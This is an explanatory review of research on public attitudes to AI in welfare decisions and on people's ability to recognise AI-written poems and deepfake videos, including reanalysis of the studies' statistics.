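Mengchen Dong, a research scientist at the Center for Humans and Machines, has since led a study of a trade-off between accuracy and speed. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people about AI systems that process benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them.

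The team surveyed 987 Americans in February 2022 and 1,462 people in the UK that September. Participants saw, for example, an AI that was one week faster but made 5% more false rejections. They then rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In December 2024, another 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems.

For each week saved, Americans accepted about 2.4% more wrongful rejections and people in the UK about 5%. The difference largely disappears when you consider how long people would otherwise wait. The American scenario had a normal wait of eight weeks and the British one four, so a week saved was 12.5% of the wait in one and 25% in the other:

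US: 2.4 / 12.5 ≈ 0.19

UK: 5 / 25 = 0.20

In both countries, people accepted about 0.2% more wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in waiting time. The 2024 study also gave 0.2, using a different method. This consistency is surprising because most participants had probably never encountered these systems. People may be better at trading accuracy against something else when they see numbers than when they move a slider between "completely accurate" and "completely explainable".

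People who claimed benefits were less willing to let an AI decide, by 5.9 points out of 100 in the US and 5.7 in the UK. In the 2024 study, where every option was an AI, claimants gave about 9% less weight to wrongful rejections than non-claimants did, and only about half as much weight to speed. This result doesn't support Dong and colleagues' statement that claimants were more averse to the AI programs "and their mistakes". Their other suggestion, that claimants care about something they weren't asked about, seems more likely to explain the reluctance.

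The team also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 points in the UK, where they earned £0.03 for each guess within five points of the true average. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US but were almost exactly right in the UK.

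Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants. The UK study supports this well, but the other two are less clear. In the first American study, the two groups' errors were of similar size, and in the 2024 study each group misjudged how much accuracy mattered to the other by about eight percentage points.

If people who have never claimed benefits misjudge those who do, the general public's average answer may be a poor guide to what claimants want. The same could be true of explanations. Someone an AI has rejected for a job may want an explanation far more than the typical survey participant does.

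In the UK study, the researchers also told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed it but were no more willing to accept the AI. Yet in the survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 59% of people in 2022 and 65% in 2024 said that clear appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI. As with explanations, people may sincerely value a safeguard even if it has little effect on their choices.

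### Beyond two countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the US and the UK. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), suggests that Americans are unusually afraid of AI. More than 10,000 participants said how much they feared AI taking over six occupations. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the US, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, according to *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

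People in nearly every country feared AI judges most, which fits the jurors' caution about criminal justice. But people can fear an AI judge without wanting an explanation from one, so this study doesn't show where people in Japan, for example, would put the slider.

### What the age of the data means

The jurors voted in 2019, and Nussberger and colleagues finished collecting their data in 2021. AI systems have since become far more accurate, and many more people have used them. By November 2024, 40% of people in the UK had used a large language model such as ChatGPT, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute.

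Wider use of AI doesn't seem to have made people more likely to put accuracy first. In the British surveys, 10% did so just as ChatGPT came out, and 8% did two years later. Over the same period, the share of people concerned about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%. In a survey by King's College London, people felt more positive about wind turbines (51%) than about AI (29%).

Better AI could also change the trade-off. In the Hunsicker experiment, choosing the opaque system over the transparent one avoided 20 mistakes in every 100 decisions. If the transparent system were right 97% of the time and the opaque one 99%, that choice would avoid only two, and more participants might prefer an explanation. The average positions on the Nussberger slider are therefore probably out of date. The greater preference for accuracy in medicine is more likely to have lasted, because it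 appeared in both the juries and the 2025 experiment.

The surveys also assumed that a very accurate AI could not explain its answers. A chatbot can now produce a fluent explanation within seconds, but that explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. Nobody in these studies had to choose between an accurate AI that gives a plausible but false explanation and a less accurate one that gives a true explanation.

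## Can people recognise AI-made poems and videos, and do they like them less?

People could usually tell GPT-2's poems from human ones when Köbis and Mossink chose the AI poems at random, but did little or no better than guessing when the researchers picked the best ones. With newer models, readers do no better than guessing, and often slightly worse, even when nobody has picked the best poems. This seems to be partly because they like those poems and assume a person wrote them. People do somewhat better than chance with faked videos, but they still miss at least half of the fakes.

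### Amateurs against GPT-2

In their first study, Köbis and Mossink gave 30 people the first two lines of a poem and asked them to write the rest, which took about 11 minutes on average. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on poems by Robert Frost, William Blake and others, then had it continue from the same two lines. They chose ten of its poems that had some poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration, and paired each with a human poem picked at random, which did not have to meet that requirement.

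Another 192 people then read ten pairs and chose the poem they preferred in each. They chose the human poem 57% of the time.

Judges who didn't know which poem was which also tried to identify the AI-made one in each pair, and earned €0.50 if they were right on one randomly chosen pair. They were right 50.2% of the time (95% interval 46.4% to 53.9%). The Bayes factor was about 25 in favour of guessing, meaning the data were about 25 times as likely if judges were guessing as under the alternative hypothesis. This is strong evidence, but it comes from only about 75 people and ten GPT-2 poems.

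Köbis and Mossink conclude that people lacked the ability to spot the AI-made poems, not the motivation. But they paid everyone who took the test, so they couldn't compare paid judges with unpaid ones. The reward was also small, since a judge who went from guessing to always being right would have earned an extra €0.25 on average.

### Professional poets and two ways of choosing

The researchers acknowledge that the first study gave GPT-2 an advantage, because its poems were compared with ones amateurs had written in a hurry. For the second study, they used published poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had the largest version of GPT-2 continue each poem from its opening lines.

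GPT-2 produced several poems for each opening. In the human selection condition, Köbis and Mossink agreed on the best one, as a writer might keep the most useful suggestion. In the random selection condition, they drew one at random from the same batch, which is closer to how an unsupervised bot posts.

Across both conditions, 384 judges preferred the professional poem 64.9% of the time. They chose it for 6.69 pairs out of ten under random selection and 6.23 under human selection. A separate group of 185 people took the detection test. They identified 6.55 pairs out of ten correctly under random selection, well above chance, but only 5.37 under human selection. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but all the figures agree on which was which.)

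The paper's title says that people "cannot differentiate" AI poetry from human poetry. In the second study, this claim depends entirely on the result for human selection, where the evidence is weak. The difference between 5.37 and the 5 expected from guessing gave p = 0.07, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. But a result that narrowly misses the threshold doesn't show that people were guessing. The average and spread of the scores give a 95% interval of

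5.37 ± 1.99 × 1.95 / √96 ≈ 4.97 to 5.77

so true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 58%. The Bayes factor was 1.79, which means that the data were less than twice as likely if people were guessing. And since the hypothesis was that people do no better than chance, a one-sided test would have been reasonable. It would have halved the p-value to about 0.035.

Some of the small advantage over guessing may have come from memory, because people who could name the poets were more often right.

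The effect of selection is much better established. Selection changed accuracy by 12 percentage points, so how well people recognise AI writing in a test depends partly on who chose the samples.

### Do people know how well they did?

In the first study, judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before the detection test, with no reward for accuracy. The average rating was 62, and Köbis and Mossink classified 69% of judges as overconfident because their rating was higher than their percentage of correct answers. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "very confident", so a judge who chose 62 wasn't necessarily predicting 62% correct answers.

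In the second study, people estimated after the test how many of the ten pairs they had got right, and earned €0.50 if their estimate was correct. On average, they estimated 5.99 and got 5.94. Köbis and Mossink suggest that payment made people more careful. It may have, but the question, its timing and the poems had also changed.

They also report that people's estimates of their own scores closely followed their actual scores, with a slope of 0.93. The degrees of freedom suggest that they forced the regression line through zero. Such a line has a slope close to 1 whenever the two averages are similar, even if people who expect high scores do no better than anyone else. Working back from the published averages and spreads gives an ordinary correlation of only about 0.2. The estimates were therefore accurate on average, but people had little idea how well they had done individually.

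### Newer models

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested AI poems without human selection. They took the first five poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten famous poets and mixed them with the poets' own. Their 1,634 participants correctly judged whether a poem was written by AI or a human 46.6% of the time, and people in a second experiment rated the AI poems higher. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the AI poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024).

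Researchers have since tested AI poems in other languages. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 for one more stanza of existing Czech poems and used whatever it wrote. Their 126 participants, mostly students and acquaintances, each judged 16 stanzas. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry, giving it workshop-style criticism of its drafts. They then tested 50 humanities students and graduates on six poems each.

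| Test | AI model | Choice of AI poems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink, first study | GPT-2 | Human selection | 50.2% |
| Köbis and Mossink, second study | GPT-2 | Human selection | 53.7% |
| Köbis and Mossink, second study | GPT-2 | Random selection | 65.5% |
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT 3.5 | First five written | 46.6% |
| Marklová and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Used as written | 45.8% |
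| Tohar and colleagues | GPT-4, coached | 18 of 30, for variety | 51.0% |

The Czech and English results are slightly but clearly below the 50% expected from guessing, so readers must have noticed some difference between the poems and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The Czech readers, who were right about 46% of the time overall, did worst on modern poetry (40.2%) and about as well as chance on nonsense verse (51.4%). Experience with poetry made no clear difference, though the sample included few experts.

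The Hebrew study is too small to show that its readers were guessing, since its 95% interval runs from 45% to 57%. It also tested a carefully coached model, GPT-4, which still could not reliably rhyme or keep a metre in Hebrew, so the poems were in free verse.

A further test, *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026), reports 44.7% accuracy but adds little. It had only 16 raters, and they scored features such as grammar and originality rather than saying whether they thought a human had written the poem. More usefully, another AI model, Gemma 4, correctly classified 93% of the AI poems and 80% of the human ones without any training on them, so software may be able to pick up differences that readers miss.

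People can recognise some kinds of AI-written text. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written answers to open survey questions 76% of the time, while AI detectors did no better than chance. Readers probably know more about how people answer questionnaires than about how people write poems.

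### Liking a work and believing a person made it

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers which of 50 pictures humans had made and which picture was their favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had judged whether a human or AI made their favourite. Of these people, 76.6% said a human had made it, whereas people with other favourites said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

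Chen and colleagues still found a gap of 22 percentage points after adjusting for the possibilities that some people call most pictures human and that popular pictures look more human. The gap was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI favourites as for human ones. Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did so believed a person had made it.

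The same pattern appears in Porter and Machery's second experiment, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader would say "human". In the Czech study, people gave an average liking score of 2.3 to stanzas they thought a human had written and 1.0 to those they thought AI had written, although they liked the stanzas actually written by AI more than the human ones.

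People may enjoy a poem more because they believe a person wrote it, or they may believe a person wrote it because they enjoyed it. Chen and colleagues can't separate these two explanations. Asking readers to rate the poem before asking who wrote it doesn't solve the problem, because they may suspect from the opening line that AI wrote it.

If readers do guess that a human wrote the poem they enjoy more, this would help explain why accuracy has fallen. The guess works when people prefer the human poems, as they did with GPT-2, but fails when they prefer the AI ones. Enjoyment can't be the only cue, though, because the judges who saw no labels in Köbis and Mossink's first study preferred the human poem 56% of the time. They would have done better in the detection test by always picking the poem they preferred as the human one.

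### Why did labels make no difference?

Many experiments have found that people rate a work lower when told that AI made it. In Porter and Machery's experiment, people told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people told that an AI had.

Köbis and Mossink expected judges to choose the human poem more often when they knew which one it was, but didn't find this effect. In the first study, judges who knew chose the human poem in an average of 5.82 out of ten pairs, compared with 5.59 for judges who didn't know. In the second, the averages were 6.44 and 6.54, respectively. The second result is precise enough to be informative, since its 95% interval runs from informed judges choosing the human poem about 4 percentage points less often to 2 points more often.

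On average, the judges said they would trust a qualified human more than an algorithm to write poetry, answering 19.5 on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the algorithm). But these answers had a correlation of only 0.13 with their choices.

Chen and colleagues don't discuss this result, but their analysis may partly explain it. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated those they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be AI-written, a gap about as large as the effect of the labels. So even without labels, people's guesses about who wrote a poem bias their ratings. Köbis and Mossink's judges knew that GPT-2 had written one poem in every pair, so those without labels may have marked down whichever one they suspected.

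But that can't fully explain it, because judges who can barely tell the poems apart will suspect the human one almost as often as GPT-2's. With accurate labels, judges should suspect only GPT-2's poems and choose the human poems more often.

The wording of the labels may matter more. Porter and Machery named famous poets such as Shakespeare, so their labels indicated a great reputation as well as human authorship. Köbis and Mossink say they told judges only which poem was human-written, and in their first study the human poet was an amateur. Their judges also compared two poems side by side, which may have drawn attention to the writing itself.

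### Faked videos

In the deepfake experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed 210 people 16 clips of strangers, each about ten seconds long. Every clip had a genuine and a faked version. Each person saw eight genuine and eight faked clips, never both versions of the same one, and knew that each clip had a 50% chance of being fake.

One group first read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do. Another could earn £3 for a correct answer on a randomly chosen clip, and a third group got neither. The groups correctly identified an average of 9.34, 9.24 and 9.11 clips, respectively. Unlike the poetry study, this one directly tested the effect of payment, but the test was weak because more than three quarters of participants already described themselves as highly motivated.

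Overall, people were right 57.6% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, so the paper title's claim that people "cannot detect deepfakes" is too strong. However, they beat chance on only five of the 16 clips.

People also called clips authentic 67.4% of the time, although they knew that only half were. Together, the two percentages imply that they recognised about 75% of the genuine clips but only 40% of the fakes. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let H be the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and F the share of genuine clips that the viewer calls fake. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

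sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means that the viewer can't tell fakes from genuine clips at all. A positive c means that the viewer is reluctant to call anything fake. With H = 40% and F = 25%:

d′ = −0.25 + 0.67 = 0.42

c = (0.25 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.46

Köbis and colleagues calculated both measures for each person and averaged them, which gave 0.484 and 0.518.

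To see how much the bias cost people, imagine that every clip gives the viewer an impression of how fake it looks. The impressions form one bell curve for genuine clips and another for fakes, with their centres d′ apart. An unbiased viewer draws the line halfway between them and is right whenever an impression falls on the correct side. If Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, the viewer's accuracy is

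Φ(d′ / 2) = Φ(0.242) ≈ 0.596

So without the bias, people would have been right about 60% of the time instead of 57.6%. The bias had little effect on how many mistakes they made, but it largely determined which ones. That could matter a great deal outside the experiment if missing a fake does more harm than doubting a genuine video.

People were also overconfident. After each clip, they gave the probability that they were right, and the average was about 78%. The scale started at 50%, so they couldn't report doing worse than chance. At the end, they estimated their total score and earned £0.50 if they were within one clip of it. They still overestimated, but the effect was only about 0.18 standard deviations. In the poetry study, overconfidence disappeared when people were paid for accurate estimates, but here people seem to have been slightly overconfident despite the payment.

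The clips were also unusual because the researchers drew them from 3,000 videos that AI classifiers had found especially hard, which doesn't necessarily make them hard for people. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, used 70 clips from the same original collection without picking out the difficult ones. Their 1,901 students got 63% right. They recognised 75% of the genuine clips and 50% of the fakes, compared with 75% and 40% in the earlier experiment. Fakes that are hard for software may therefore be somewhat harder for people too.

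Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also compared people with detection programs. People did better on the videos, where the better of two programs was right only 49% of the time, largely because it called 86% of the genuine clips fake. Neither program had been trained on that video collection. On still photographs of faces, the better program got 97% right, while another 2,203 students got 49% and mostly took the artificial faces for real ones. Whether people or software do better depends heavily on the material and on what the software was trained on. The video collection dates from 2020, so neither experiment shows how well people can spot videos from current generators.
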